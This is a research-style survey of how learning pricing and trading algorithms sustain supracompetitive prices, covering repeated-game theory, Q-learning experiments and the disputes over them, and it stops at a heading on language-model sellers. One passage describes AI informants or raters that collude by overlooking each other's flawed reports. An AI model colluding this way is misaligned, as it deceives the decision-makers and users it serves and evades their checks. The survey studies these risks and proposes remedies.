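# Collusion among trained AI agents in markets, and how market design and joint training can prevent it

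## What is collusion, and when can it last?

Collusion is behaviour that raises a group's joint reward above what independent self-interest would yield, and harms those the market serves. The familiar examples are firms that keep their prices high together or take turns winning contracts. Software now makes many pricing and bidding decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites a sample of best-selling Amazon items in which more than a third of the vendors had automated their pricing by 2015. Some pricing programs follow rules that a person wrote, while others learn a strategy from experience and may learn to keep prices high without being told to.

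The same worry applies to software agents that forecast or grade one another's work, since they may earn more as a group by serving their users worse. Economists studied how such arrangements last before these agents existed, and a small example illustrates most of what they learned.

### Competitive and monopoly prices

Suppose two sellers offer identical goods and have no costs. In each round they set their prices simultaneously, and buyers go to the cheaper seller or split evenly if the prices match. The most the two can earn together is 100 per round, which they earn if both charge the monopoly price, the price a single owner of both shops would set. Each seller then earns 50.

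A seller that prices slightly below the monopoly price takes the whole market and nearly all of the 100. Its rival can do the same in reply, and the undercutting stops only when the price has fallen to cost, which here is zero. At that point neither seller can gain by changing its own price alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices. The competitive price is the price at the Nash equilibrium of a single round, and any price above it is supracompetitive. Harrington (2019) points out in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* that competing firms each do as well as they can individually, yet all of them would profit more if they raised prices together.

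Profits fall to zero because the goods are identical. When products differ, some buyers stay with the more expensive seller, so the competitive price is above cost. In the simulated market of Calvano and colleagues, sellers have a margin of about 47 percent under competition and about twice that under full collusion. A high margin is therefore not evidence of collusion unless we know what the competitive margin would be.

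### The profit gain

Researchers usually report how far a market has moved from competition towards monopoly with an index called the profit gain:

Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

All three profits are per seller. The profit gain is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. In the example, the competitive profit is 0 and the monopoly profit is 50 each, so if the two sellers average 35 each, the profit gain is 0.7. The learning algorithms of Calvano and colleagues ended with profit gains between 0.7 and 0.9. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) still uses this formula.

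The index can mislead in three ways. Simulated sellers often choose from a short list of prices that may not include the exact competitive price. Calvano and colleagues calculate that their index would be about 0.12 if their sellers merely settled on the listed price just above the competitive one. Profit also changes little with price near the monopoly level, so the index can be close to 1 even when prices are somewhat below monopoly. Most importantly, a high score does not show why profits are high. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* notes that a large profit gain might come from chaotic pricing, or from sellers that charge high prices whatever their rivals do.

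Harrington reserves the word "collusion" for strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing. High prices alone don't qualify, he argues, because a government price floor also produces supracompetitive prices without anyone colluding. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, use the word more broadly, to cover any case where learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no human designed. Buyers pay the same whatever the cause of the high prices, but the cause affects how long those prices will last. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would soon discard an algorithm that grossly fails to maximise profit, but would have no reason to replace one that keeps its price high because cutting it would lower profit.

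### Explicit and tacit collusion

Collusion is explicit when the parties agree to it, and tacit when they sustain it without any agreement or message between them. In *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) call the tacit kind "collusion" only because its prices may resemble those of a cartel. They suggest that "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers.

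Algorithms can be involved in both explicit and tacit collusion. *AI and collusion* (2026), a post by the United Kingdom's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes an explicit case in which two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and then used pricing software to carry out the agreement. Rivals may also coordinate through a shared pricing service by giving it confidential data. Tacit collusion could arise where firms run programs that predictably match price rises and punish cuts, or where advanced systems reach a coordinated outcome on their own. The CMA describes the research on such outcomes as an emerging field with no overall consensus. The distinction between explicit and tacit collusion matters a great deal legally because the law mostly targets agreements rather than high prices.

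It matters less for whether collusion can last. No court will enforce a cartel contract, so even sellers who have explicitly agreed to collude need a reason to comply. Harrington describes collusion as a self-enforcing contract, in which complying must always be in each firm's own interest.

### When undercutting does not pay

In a single round, undercutting is always profitable. Repetition changes this because a rival can respond in the next round to what a seller does in this one. Suppose both sellers follow what economists call a grim trigger. They charge the monopoly price until one of them undercuts it, and then both price at cost forever.

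Whether the rule holds depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight between 0 and 1 that a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Profit two rounds away has the weight δ², and so on. The seller then compares two streams of profit:

Keep the high price: 50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

Undercut: 100 + 0 + 0 + … = 100

Keeping the high price is at least as good as undercutting when 50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, or δ ≥ 1/2. The threshold of 1/2 is the critical discount factor. A seller with δ = 0.9 values continued collusion at 500 and will not give it up for 100. A seller with δ = 0.4 values it at only about 83 and undercuts.

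With n sellers each earns 100/n per round, while a price-cutter still takes the full 100. The condition becomes (100/n) / (1 − δ) ≥ 100, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Collusion is harder to sustain with more sellers because each has more to gain by cheating and less to lose afterwards. In an example from Ivaldi and colleagues, two sellers with a discount factor of δ = 0.6 can hold the monopoly price, but three cannot. For the same reason, when market shares are unequal, the smallest seller is the most tempted to cheat. A seller with a share s of the market needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep colluding, so one with 30 percent needs at least 0.7.

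If δ reflects only an interest rate R per round, then δ = 1/(1 + R), and these thresholds let two sellers collude at any rate up to 100 percent per round and three at any rate up to 50 percent. When a round lasts a day or an hour, ordinary interest rates are far lower, so impatience about money will seldom prevent collusion among a few sellers. The discount factor can also represent the chance that the game continues. In the laboratory market of *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), each round has a 95 percent chance of leading to another, which corresponds to δ = 0.95.

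Ivaldi and colleagues set out two conditions that the punishment must meet. The cheat must lose enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, and carrying out the punishment must be in the other sellers' interest once somebody has cheated. Pricing at cost meets the second condition in the example, because it is each seller's best reply to a rival that prices at cost. The price war doesn't have to last forever. A seller that cheats gains 50 in that round and loses 50 in every round of the war, so a war of T rounds deters cheating if δ + δ² + … + δ^T ≥ 1. At δ = 0.9, one round is not quite enough, but two are.

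One round of punishment is sometimes enough to sustain collusion. The algorithm in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* colludes at a price of 4 and punishes a price cut for one round. Prices there are whole numbers, so a seller that undercuts has to drop to 3. It then earns 180, instead of the 120 it would have earned from an even split at 4. The 60 it gains is less than the 120 it loses in the punishment round. In the first example, by contrast, a seller could double its earnings by undercutting very slightly.

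Other features of a market also affect the threshold. Ivaldi and colleagues show that if an outsider may enter in any future round with probability one half, and drives profits to zero when it does, two sellers need a discount factor of 2/3 rather than 1/2, because they have less future profit to protect. If demand varies randomly between 50 percent above and 50 percent below its average, they need 0.6, because cheating is most profitable when demand is high. Differences between products can lower the threshold, because a price cut wins only some of the rival's buyers, but they can also raise it, because a price war still leaves everyone some profit. In the market that Calvano and colleagues simulate, the threshold is about 0.40.

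### Why speed and visible prices help

So far the rival has responded in the very next round. Suppose instead that a price-cutter has the market to itself for k rounds, counting the round of the cut, before anyone reacts. It then collects 100 in each of those rounds and nothing afterwards:

100 + 100δ + … + 100δ^(k−1) = 100 (1 − δ^k) / (1 − δ)

Setting this against the value of collusion, (100/n) / (1 − δ), gives the condition

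δ^k ≥ 1 − 1/n.

Ivaldi and colleagues derive the two-seller version for a market in which firms fix their prices for several periods at a time. An immediate response corresponds to k = 1. At δ = 0.9 with two sellers, collusion survives a lag of 6 rounds, because 0.9⁶ is about 0.53, but fails at 7, because 0.9⁷ is about 0.48. Cheating for six rounds without a response is worth about 469, and cheating for seven is worth about 522, compared with 500 for continuing to collude. With more sellers, collusion survives only much shorter lags.

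| Sellers | Profit per seller and round | Critical discount factor (immediate response) | Longest lag that collusion survives at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 0.50 | 6 rounds |
| 3 | 33.3 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 5 | 20 | 0.80 | 2 rounds |
| 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 1 round |

When sellers can change prices more often, they can retaliate sooner against a rival who undercuts them. If sellers give next week's profit a weight of 0.9 relative to this week's and can change prices once a week, at most 10 of them can sustain the monopoly price. If they can change prices daily, the weight on the next day's profit is about 0.985, and the limit rises to 66. That many sellers might still fail to settle on a common price, but the temptation to cheat would no longer be what stops them. Buyers can make collusion harder by placing larger, less frequent orders. Ivaldi and colleagues mention that the US government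 bought vaccines in bulk to undo collusion. Each contract was then worth more to a seller who undercut the others, and the others had to wait longer for a chance to retaliate.

Rivals must notice a price cut before they can respond to it. A seller that can reprice every minute but learns its rival's prices only once a month has a lag of a month, so hidden prices weaken collusion much as slow repricing does. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market where sellers see only their own sales and some rounds have no buyers. A seller with no customers cannot tell whether its rival has cheated or nobody was buying. If it never retaliates, its rival can cheat without punishment, so it must sometimes start a price war when the only cause was a lack of buyers. With two sellers, the critical discount factor rises to 1 / (2(1 − m)), where m is the probability of a round without buyers. For m = 0.2 that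 is 0.625, and once m exceeds one half, collusion cannot last however patient the sellers are.

*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos, 2026) contrasts two schemes meant to help motorists compare petrol prices. Since 2001, Western Australia has required stations to update their prices simultaneously, once a day. Most academic work on the scheme points to higher prices and tacit collusion, though its effect has long been in dispute. Germany made prices transparent without imposing a common timetable, and the results favoured competition. Fast repricing can hardly explain the Australian result, since stations change prices only once a day. The shared timetable may explain it, because it makes every price cut easy to see and answer the next day, but the two countries also differ in other ways. In the paper's simulations, collusion between learning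 algorithms survived unsynchronised updates when each could see its rival's current price, but was fragile when each could see only an average of past prices.

### What the folk theorem leaves open

The grim trigger can support many outcomes besides an even split at the monopoly price. A general result called the folk theorem describes which ones. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, gave it a standard modern form. Informally, if a game repeats without a known end and the players are patient enough, any feasible outcome can last as an equilibrium if it gives each player more than the payoff the others could hold it down to. Their proof covers all two-player games, and larger games under a technical condition. Much of the proof is about making punishment credible by ensuring that a player that fails to help punish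 a cheat can expect to be punished in turn.

In the two-seller example, each seller can hold the other's profit to zero, so every division of the 100 that leaves both with something becomes possible as δ approaches 1. At δ = 0.9, even a split of 90 to 10 can last, as can a lower price at which each seller earns 10. Competition also remains an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are, because a seller whose rival always prices at cost can do no better than to price at cost too.

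The theorem therefore shows which outcomes can last, but not which will occur. Ivaldi and colleagues make a similar point about the theory in general, which gives little guidance on whether a particular industry will coordinate, or on which equilibrium. Coordinating on an equilibrium may be harder than sustaining it. Sellers of different products may not know what counts as a breach. For example, Ivaldi and colleagues ask whether a Christmas promotion would fall within the spirit of a tacit understanding.

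The argument also fails if the sellers know which round is last. Both undercut in that round because they have no future cooperation to protect. Since they will undercut in the last round whatever happens, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Fudenberg and Maskin accept this logic for the prisoner's dilemma, the standard game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. They add that people in experiments often cooperate anyway when the game is long, and that a small doubt about the other player's rationality can restore cooperation.

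### Trained agents, as sellers and as informants

The folk theorem leaves open which of many possible outcomes will occur. For software, training settles this, and programs can be trained in different ways. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a reward after each, and comes to favour those that have brought higher rewards. Q-learning, the method used in most pricing experiments, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. The programs of Calvano and colleagues start with no knowledge of their market and learn by competing with each other, so each program's rival is also changing as it learns. Developers train a large language model on large datasets before it sets any prices, and a firm then instructs it in ordinary language. Fish and colleagues instruct theirs to pursue long-term profit, without specifying how. In both cases a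 person influences how much weight the program gives to future profit, through a parameter in Q-learning and through the wording of the instructions for a language model, so the patience that collusion needs is partly a design choice.

The calculation above assumes that players weigh the consequences of a price cut, but trained programs may not. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) cites work in which simple learners that could not punish still reached prices above the competitive level, and work that attributes such prices to estimation errors the learners come to share. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows in theory that such prices can also arise when one seller commits to an algorithm that contains no threat and the other responds to it. The critical discount factor is therefore the lowest at which retaliation can sustain collusion, but high prices may appear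 below it for other reasons.

The same argument applies to agents that don't sell goods. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026), which proposes a learning rule meant to remove collusion sustained by threats, treats the problem as one of repeated games in general. For example, two agents might act as informants, earning rewards for supplying information to a decision-maker. Each earns 50 per round as long as both overlook the flaws in the other's reports. An informant that exposes the other earns 100 once, but afterwards each checks the other closely and neither earns anything extra. These payoffs match those of the two sellers, so the threshold is again 1/2. Exposing the other informant corresponds to cutting the price, and the collusion harms the decision-maker instead of the buyer.

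How well the analogy fits depends on how the informants are rewarded. An agent scored only against what later happens has less reason to care what the others report than one whose reward depends on their reports. Two raters rewarded just for agreeing with each other are at the other extreme. If both give top marks without reading anything, neither can gain by being the only one to read, so their collusion requires no patience or threats.

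## How do trial-and-error learners arrive at high prices?

In simulated markets, sellers that use Q-learning usually end up charging well above the competitive price. Researchers disagree about why, and the choice of remedy depends on the cause.

### The Q-learning update

A Q-learning seller keeps a table. Each row stands for a situation the seller might face, known as a state, and each column for a price it might charge. The number in a cell, written Q(s, a), is the seller's current estimate of the total discounted profit it will earn if it charges price a in state s and prices as well as it can from then on. A round has four steps:

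1. The seller finds the row for the current state, s.
2. It charges a price, a. Usually this is the price with the highest estimate in the row, but sometimes the seller picks one at random.
3. It collects the round's profit, π, and observes the new state, s′.
4. It updates the one cell it has just used:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × highest Q in row s′]

The expression in brackets is a new estimate, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best price in the state that followed. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the seller moves from the old estimate towards the new one. Suppose the old estimate is 6.00, the round brings a profit of 0.33, and the highest estimate in the row for the new state is 6.20. With α = 0.15 and δ = 0.95, the new estimate is 0.33 + 0.95 × 6.20 = 6.22. The cell then rises to 0.85 × 6.00 + 0.15 × 6.22, or about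 6.03.

A rival affects the update only through the profits and states that follow each price. The update contains nothing about demand, costs or the rival's intentions. A single learner in an unchanging environment will eventually find the best policy if it keeps trying every price in every state. As Calvano and colleagues explain, this guarantee fails when two learners face each other, because each one's environment changes as the other learns. Researchers therefore have to run the programs to find out whether a pair reaches stable behavior, and at what prices.

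### The market and the training

In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, two sellers each have a unit cost of 1 and choose among 15 prices from 1.43 to 1.97. Each earns roughly 0.22 per round at the competitive price of about 1.47 and roughly 0.34 at the monopoly price of about 1.93. At prices in between, a seller can gain by undercutting its rival. If both charge 1.78, for example, each earns about 0.32, but a seller that cuts its price to 1.62 earns about 0.35 in that round and leaves its rival with 0.24.

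The state is the pair of prices from the previous round, so each seller's table has 15 × 15 = 225 states and 3,375 cells. One round of memory is enough for a seller to punish a rival's price cut, which a seller with no memory could not do.

At first the sellers choose prices entirely at random. The probability of a random price in round t is e^(−βt), and β is 4 × 10⁻⁶ in the setting the researchers examine most closely. At that rate, the sellers still choose randomly 67 percent of the time after 100,000 rounds, 14 percent after 500,000, and 2 percent after a million. A seller visits each cell about 20 times through random choice alone. The starting estimates are calculated as if the rival priced at random, and they have little effect after that many updates.

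A session ends when neither seller's preferred price in any state has changed for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of α and β. Nearly all sessions settled, taking from about 400,000 rounds to several million. If a round lasted five minutes, 850,000 rounds would take eight years. Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that learning is slow, but point out that profits begin to rise long before it is complete, and that a firm could do much of the training offline.

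In the closely examined setting, the average profit gain was 0.85. The sellers settled on one common price in only 28 percent of sessions. In the others, they charged different prices or moved through a repeating cycle. The profit gain fell to 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. It also fell below 0.6 when a competitor entered and left the market at random, the change that hindered collusion most.

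Two further experiments suggest that the sellers were not simply bad at learning. When Calvano and colleagues removed the sellers' memory, profits fell close to the competitive level. When they lowered the discount factor to 0.35, just below the level needed for a grim trigger to sustain the monopoly price, the profit gain fell to 0.16, little more than the coarse price list would produce by itself. Oddly, the gain rose slightly again at still lower discount factors, which the researchers think is because the discount factor also affects how quickly the update replaces old information.

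### What followed a forced price cut

To test whether the sellers had learned to punish each other, Calvano and colleagues let a pair settle, then forced one seller to cut its price for a single round to the level that would earn it the most in that round. The rival kept following its learned rule, and the forced seller returned to its own rule in the next round.

The rival responded by cutting its price from 1.78 to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. Both sellers then gradually raised their prices back to the starting level, usually within five to seven rounds. The seller forced to make the original cut gained in the first round but lost more afterwards. The cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases and reduced that seller's discounted profit by 3 to 4 percent on average.

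Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to reward high prices and punish price cuts. After a very small cut, both sellers dropped their prices further in the next round. This might well be the start of a punishment, since it would not be expected if prices were simply drifting back to their usual level. Profits were also higher in settings where the programs responded more harshly to cuts.

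This became the founding result of the field. Earlier experiments had found Q-learners restricting output, but they did so even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future, which suggested poor learning. Calvano and colleagues were the first to document strategies that resembled those in the theory of collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) lists later simulations with similar outcomes, including markets where sellers take turns setting prices or observe each other imperfectly. Language models, covered in the next section, also reach high prices, but within a few dozen rounds rather than hundreds of thousands.

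### Retaliation or incomplete learning?

Alternatively, the sellers may keep prices high because they never learn that undercutting is profitable. Each update changes only the estimate for the price a seller has just charged, so its estimate for an untried price may be badly wrong, and nothing corrects the error once random exploration has faded.

Abada and Lambin traced high prices to this kind of failure. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* says their learners kept too little information about the past to carry out a threat. The learners still reached high prices when their ability to explore was limited, but not when it was unrestricted. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also cites an analysis in which Q-learners with enough exploration did not collude. In the experiments of Calvano and colleagues, however, profit gains tended to be highest when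 exploration was extensive, although they eventually fell as it was prolonged further.

Banchio and Mantegazza proposed a different mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling. Suppose two sellers with no memory both charge a high price. One tries a lower price, earns more, and keeps charging it. The other loses its customers and soon lowers its price too. From then on, each seller's estimate of the profit from the low price reflects what it earns when both prices are low, rather than what it would earn by undercutting. The two estimates fall together, and both sellers return to the high price at about the same time. They end up comparing "both high" with "both low", as if choosing jointly, although neither has threatened the other.

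Asker, Fershtman and Pakes changed the standard update, in which a seller learns only about the price it charged. Their sellers also calculate what every other price would have earned against the rival's actual price, and update those estimates too. This brought prices down to the competitive level for sellers that care only about the current round. The method requires a seller to know enough about demand to calculate these hypothetical profits.

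In *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine and Spurious*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, the Bologna group, replied that Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had studied sellers that explore mechanically. Such a seller starts with profit estimates that are far too high, so each price it tries earns less than expected and it moves on to the next. The group maintains that high prices reached this way may be spurious, but that sellers that explore at random learn to collude genuinely. The group's 2020 experiments included a version of the mechanical case, and those sellers colluded almost perfectly.

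Other critics accepted the experiment but questioned the forced price cut as evidence. After the cut, the rival lowers its price too, both prices recover, and the original cut loses money. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel showed that a pair of strategies can produce this pattern without being an equilibrium or a scheme of reward and punishment. They argued that a proper test would have to check every possible deviation, and they ran such a test for a market with two prices. Epivent and Lambin found that forcing a seller to *raise* its price set off the same price war.

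*Learning to Charge More* (2025) suggests that each side could be right about some learners. It gives conditions under which Q-learners hold a high price without any punishment, and others under which they behave like a grim trigger. The conditions for collusion without punishment are stricter than those for reaching high prices in the long run, because the learners must charge the high price in every state.

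### An audit of the learned strategies

For *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, two researchers at the University of São Paulo trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the Bologna market, stopped all learning, and tested the tables. They reproduced the original pattern. When they forced one seller to cut its price, the rival lowered its price in almost every pair, and the cut lost money in 92 percent of pairs.

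They then forced one seller up to the monopoly price. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other seller again cut its price, from an average of about 1.78 to 1.51, before both returned to their usual prices. This could still be collusion if the sellers' rule is to punish every departure from the agreed price, but it would be strange to punish a price increase that sends customers to the other seller.

The recovery was also weak evidence. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 states eventually led to the same price or cycle of prices, so those sellers would have recovered from any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had found nearly the same in 92 percent of their sessions, and took it as a sign that the sellers had learned to restart cooperation. Training clearly contributed to the recovery, because pairs of random tables returned only 70 percent of the time and took almost three times as long. The researchers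 also wrote punishment rules by hand and fitted them into the same 225-row table, so the sellers could have learned such rules but did not.

The most important test measured whether a seller could earn more by pricing differently. The researchers held the rival's table fixed and calculated the seller's most profitable plan against it, allowing price changes in any number of rounds. That plan raised the seller's discounted profit by 17.5 percent on average. Only one of the 1,024 pairs had both sellers already earning as much as they could against each other.

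This seems to contradict Calvano and colleagues, who reported that both sellers were playing a best response in about half their sessions and were losing only 0.2 percent of their profit on average. The audit attributes the difference to the deviations that each study considered. According to the audit, the earlier calculation tested whether a seller could gain by changing one price and then going back to its learned rule. A series of price changes can be profitable even when no single change is. The audit's explanation is plausible because Calvano and colleagues solve a set of linear equations for the value of each price, which suggests that they held the seller's later behaviour fixed.

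Differences in training also explain part of the gap. The main audit trained every pair for two million rounds and periodically restarted the market. In five pairs trained under the original stopping rule, the best plan still gained 10.4 percent, compared with 17.5 percent in the main audit. Five pairs are too few to show how large the effect is.

The two sets of results fit together reasonably well. A rival's response makes a brief price cut unprofitable, which helps keep prices high among sellers that experiment with one price at a time. It would not stop a seller that could plan several rounds ahead from cutting its price. Tests with unfamiliar partners show that the strategies are also specific to the pair that learned them. Buyers pay the high price in either case.

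### Which test matters, and for which remedy

Both explanations predict a price war after a forced cut, so distinguishing them requires calculating the seller's most profitable plan. If that plan is to keep the price high because the rival would respond to anything else, retaliation is sustaining the price. If another plan would earn more, the seller has failed to find it. With 225 states, a computer can do this calculation exactly, but an investigator would need access to the rival's pricing rule. Calvano and colleagues note that authorities could subpoena pricing programs and test them in a simulation of the industry, which is impossible with human managers.

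A second test changes how the sellers are trained but keeps the market the same. If prices fall when sellers explore more, or when they also update their estimates for prices they didn't charge, the high prices depended on missing information. If prices stay high, incomplete learning is a less convincing explanation.

Where retaliation sustains high prices, a market operator can make price cuts harder to observe or slower to answer, and a regulator can look for programs that punish them. These measures would do little where incomplete learning keeps prices high, because there is no threat of retaliation to remove. Better exploration might help, and firms might buy better programs themselves, since they could gain 17.5 percent by doing so. Those programs might find the profitable price cuts that Q-learners miss, but they might instead learn to retaliate well enough to make those cuts unprofitable.

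The audit instead proposes disrupting the pairing by letting a new seller enter or by making firms retrain their programs. This would break up the coordination these sellers had learned, but the effect might be temporary, because programs that keep learning can come to coordinate again with a new partner.

How learners arrive at high prices also matters for the law. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* argues that a pair of learners with no punishment scheme is harder to fit into legal categories built around agreements.

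### High prices from a learner with low regret

In the cases so far, high prices have come either from threats or from sellers that fail to maximise their profit. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that neither is necessary. Its argument uses the concept of regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned by following a different rule if its rival's actions had stayed the same. In the simplest version, the alternative rule is to charge the single best price in every round. A no-regret algorithm guarantees that average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the rival does. This seems a sensible property for a pricing program, and it doesn't involve punishing anyone.

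In the paper's main model, two sellers have no costs, the one with the lower price makes the sale, and the monopoly price is 1. The first seller, the learner, commits to a no-regret algorithm. The second, the optimiser, then chooses the rule that earns it the most against that algorithm.

Suppose the optimiser draws a random price between 0 and 1 in each round. If the learner charges p, it makes the sale with probability 1 − p and earns p(1 − p) on average. This is highest at p = 1/2, so a no-regret learner settles there and earns 1/4. It has no reason to go lower because the optimiser often charges more. The optimiser undercuts it in half the rounds, at an average price of 1/4, and so earns 1/8 on average. Buyers pay 3/8 on average, although the competitive price is close to zero.

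The optimiser can do better by choosing its random prices more carefully. It charges the full price of 1 in about 37 percent of rounds (exactly 1/e, where e ≈ 2.718). In the others it draws from prices between 0.37 and 1, so that overall its price is above any p in that range with probability 0.37/p. The learner then earns p × 0.37/p = 0.37 on average wherever in the range it sets its price, and a very small adjustment to the optimiser's prices makes it prefer a price just below 1. The optimiser then makes the sale whenever its own price is lower, and also earns 0.37 on average. Buyers pay about 0.74 on average, close to three quarters of the monopoly price. The paper's numerical search, which covers lists of up to 200 prices, finds the same average.

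The optimiser keeps the learner's price high by giving up more than a third of the sales. It never reacts to what the learner does, so it cannot be threatening the learner. The learner is responding as well as it can to the prices it faces. If the learner's algorithm meets a stricter standard called no swap regret, the two pricing rules form an approximate equilibrium. That standard compares the learner's profit with what it would have earned by replacing each price it used with the best alternative for those same rounds.

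The result makes it harder to regulate algorithms one at a time. Other researchers have shown that prices become competitive if both sellers have no swap regret, and audits of regret build on that work. In this result, one seller passes such a test and prices are still high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* also proves that prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers use common no-regret algorithms that respond to the rival's average past behaviour. The highest price on the list of available prices always does worse than some lower one, so both sellers abandon it, and then the same happens to the next highest. The number of rounds the proof allows for this grows extremely quickly with the length of the list, so the proof doesn't show that prices would fall within a practical time.

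The results have other limitations. The theorems guarantee only that prices stay above a small fixed fraction of the monopoly price, and the figure of 0.74 comes from the numerical search. The main model has only two sellers and a fixed amount of demand, and the learner has to keep its algorithm while its rival exploits its predictability. No experiment in the paper shows firms behaving this way.

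### Traders that hold back what they know

The answer to the dispute over Q-learning may differ from market to market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) found both retaliation and incomplete learning in the same model of a securities market, under different conditions.

In the model, a few speculators trade a new asset in every round and receive private information about its value. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value. A third group of investors ignores the news and buys more when the price is low. A market maker sees the total flow of orders and sets the price, trying to keep it close to the asset's value without holding too much of the asset.

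A speculator with good news wants to buy, but the more it buys, the closer the price moves to the true value and the less profit remains for every informed speculator. They would earn more together if each traded cautiously, but any one could gain in the current round by trading more aggressively. Cautious trading corresponds to keeping a high price in the pricing experiments.

The speculators cannot see each other's orders, so they have to infer them from the price. In theory they can collude with a price trigger. They all trade cautiously until the price reacts too strongly to the news, which suggests that somebody has traded aggressively, and then they all trade aggressively for a time. This works only if the price is a good indication of what the speculators did. It is a poor indication when there is a lot of noise trading. It is also poor when too few investors ignore the news, because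 speculators then have to trade cautiously anyway to avoid giving away their information, and it is hard to tell from the price whether one of them traded aggressively.

Dou and colleagues replaced the speculators with Q-learning programs whose state consisted of the last price, the last asset's value and the current asset's value. Where noise was low and many investors ignored the news, the programs came to behave much as the theory describes. At first they traded aggressively, which had been profitable when their rivals acted at random, but the profits declined as all of them did so. Through occasional exploration, they then learned that cautious trading earned more after rounds in which the price had moved only moderately. Cautious trading kept producing moderate price movements, so it sustained itself. After a large movement, aggressive trading still earned the most, and the programs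 went back to it for a while.

In noisier markets the programs could not detect this pattern, yet in many cases they still earned more than the competitive profit. Dou and colleagues attribute this to a bias in learning. An aggressive trade can turn out badly because of what noise traders happened to do in that round. The program then lowers its estimate for aggressive trading and stops using it, even if it is worth keeping, so it never corrects the estimate. After a lucky result, the program keeps making the trade and soon corrects the estimate. The researchers call the route that relies on detecting the pattern "artificial intelligence" and the one that relies on biased learning "artificial stupidity".

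Their results suggest that remedies that only make monitoring harder may fail. Adding noise can defeat the price trigger, but the programs may then collude through the learning bias instead. In either case they trade less on their information, so prices reflect less of what informed traders know. In an earlier version, Dou, Goldstein and Ji add that liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price, can also fall. The harm is therefore wider than in a product market, since it can reach people who rely on market prices for information.

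Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that the researchers use the word "collusion" while denying any agreement, communication or intent. The complaint about language is reasonable, especially for the route that involves no retaliation, but it doesn't affect the finding that the speculators earn more and prices contain less information. A more serious limitation is that the traders are simulated, and real trading firms may use quite different strategies. Slow learning is less of an obstacle in financial markets than in retail because, as Calvano and colleagues observe, millions of interactions can take place within days or even hours.

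### From simulations to petrol stations

It is unclear how much of this applies to the software that firms use. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* finds no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in commercial pricing. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which can apply what it learns in one state to similar ones, so it may learn much faster. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* leaves open whether such agents would learn to retaliate properly. Most of the paper's tests would work on these agents, but its enumeration of all 225 states would not.

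The number of prices on the list could also matter. In the audit, increasing it from 15 to 200 without lengthening the training lowered the average price from 64 percent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level to 23 percent. Calvano and colleagues had found a smaller effect, with a profit gain of 0.70 for 100 prices. The two studies use different measures and training rules, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that small price lists make collusion look easier.

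Evidence from real markets is scarce. The CMA refers to only a few empirical studies, including one by Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) that examined how German petrol stations' margins changed as pricing software spread. According to Lee, margins in local markets with two competing firms rose after both had adopted the software, but not when only one had.

Margins rose only when both firms had adopted the software, which suggests some interaction between the programs or between the firms using them. Tacit collusion would fit this pattern. If the software had simply predicted demand better, a single adopter should have been able to raise its margin too.

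Higher margins where both firms use pricing software could have causes other than trial-and-error learning. Firms choose whether to buy the software, so a study has to separate its effects from whatever led both firms to adopt it. Two stations might also have used the same supplier, which could have coordinated their prices without either program learning to do so. Investigators cannot tell from margins whether a station's program would have punished a rival's price cut or had merely failed to try cutting its own price. They would need to examine the programs themselves, and Calvano and colleagues note that firms rarely disclose how their pricing software works.

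Other field evidence suggests the pattern differs between markets. Lee also cites work by Brown and MacKay in which all sellers' prices rose when only some sellers adopted faster pricing technology. That is closer to the case of the learner and the optimiser, where an advantage on one side is enough to raise both sellers' prices.

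## Do language-model agents collude, and under what conditions?

Q-learners train slowly, which is one reason to doubt that firms would use them to set prices. A large language model avoids this problem because it has already learned from a vast body of text, including textbook accounts of pricing and competition, and a shop can put it to work with a paragraph of instructions. In several simulated markets, sellers using these models reached prices well above the competitive level within a few hundred rounds, without being told to cooperate. How high prices go depends heavily on each seller's choice of model, the wording of the instructions and the market data the model receives.

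### The experiment with GPT-4

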